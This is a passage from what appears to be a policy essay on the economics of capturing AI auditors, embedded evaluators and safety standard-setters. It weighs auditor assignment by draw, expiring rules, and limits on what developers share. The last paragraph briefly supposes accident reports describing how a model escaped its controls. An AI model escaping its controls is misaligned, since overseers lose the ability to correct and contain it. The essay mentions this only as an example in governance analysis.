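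Suppose a developer would gain 300 million dollars by releasing a model two months earlier, and pays its auditor 5 million a year. If the auditor objects, the developer can hire a more lenient one next year. The threat of losing 5 million a year may be enough to sway the auditor without a bribe. Being able to switch providers protects users from a captured AI system, but it also lets a developer avoid a careful auditor.

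A single auditor for all five developers would stop them from shopping around, but it would be a much bigger target for capture. Five early releases would be worth 1.5 billion dollars, and a developer might also pay to have its rivals' models held back. Keeping several auditors and having someone other than the developers assign them would probably be better. If a public draw assigned each developer one of four auditors, a developer that had captured one would have only a one-in-four chance of getting it, so capturing that auditor would be worth 75 million dollars to the developer instead of 300 million. The organiser of the draw would also be worth capturing, but a draw is fairly easy to hold in public.

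Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they could examine how a developer trains its models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers may also come to see problems as they do, even without being bribed. Developers could reduce this risk by letting evaluators rotate between companies and publish their findings without permission. However, an evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would know things about Anthropic that would be useful to OpenAI.

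### What would capture of a standard-setter be worth?

A public body could set one minimum standard for everyone. This would solve the problem of six low minimums, and developers who followed it would not be agreeing among themselves. But the standard could also keep out competitors. In the earlier model, five equal developers each earn 4 billion dollars a year before training costs, and ten would each earn 1 billion. If the cost of staying at the frontier fell to 1 billion a year, ten developers could break even. If newcomers could not afford to meet the safety standard and only the five existing developers remained, each would make a profit of 3 billion, so the standard would be worth 15 billion a year to the five together.

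Newcomers would lobby on the other side, but some could not because they would not exist yet. Existing developers might also fight one another over the details. If the standard required a pause above some level of capability, the second-placed developer would want that level set between its own model's and the leader's.

Politicians might want control of the body for other reasons. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The administration was already using a similar power. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic earned about 1.3 billion dollars a week in the third quarter. If a tenth of that depended on its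 newest model, a four-week suspension would cost it about 500 million dollars.

An official who could impose such a loss without giving reasons could demand a lot in exchange for not imposing it. In a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, the power to block models would increase the punishment for refusing. This is a realistic danger, because Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the task force that arranged the Accord's deadlines. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make the power less useful for punishment, but they would also slow the body down in a real emergency.

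Even so, capturing a standard-setter would be worth less than capturing a single planner. The standard-setter could keep competitors out or delay a model, but it would not decide how each AI system weighed its users' interests, and it could not tax those who disliked its decisions.

### Narrow rules that expire

Time limits make a rule less valuable to capture. Suppose the five developers value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A standard that earns them $15 billion a year forever is worth $150 billion to them, but one that expires after two years is worth $28.5 billion, so they would have much less reason to fight for it.

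The saving depends on whether the rule actually expires. If the developers expect to win each renewal nine times out of ten, the two-year rule is worth about 105 billion, and lobbyists fight over it again every two years. A useful rule could also lapse at a bad time because Congress was too busy to renew it. As a compromise, a standard could continue only if an independent review found that it still reduced a specific danger, but developers would then try to influence the reviewer.

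Limiting what developers share may work better, because it can withhold the information a cartel needs. Developers could share safety methods, descriptions of attacks and accident reports, but keep prices, customers and release dates to themselves. If a test revealed a danger that other developers needed to know about, the developer could tell an evaluator, who would warn them without describing the unreleased model.

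Keeping capabilities secret might make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams take at least as many precautions when they know nothing about one another's capabilities as when they know something. A rule that let rivals share how to make a model safe, but not how capable their models were, would therefore help against both unsafe racing and collusion. The rule would be hard to apply, because a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls also reveals a lot about what it can do. Developers would have an incentive to stretch the definition of safety to cover anything they wanted to know about their rivals, and whoever set that definition would have to expect legal pressure from them.
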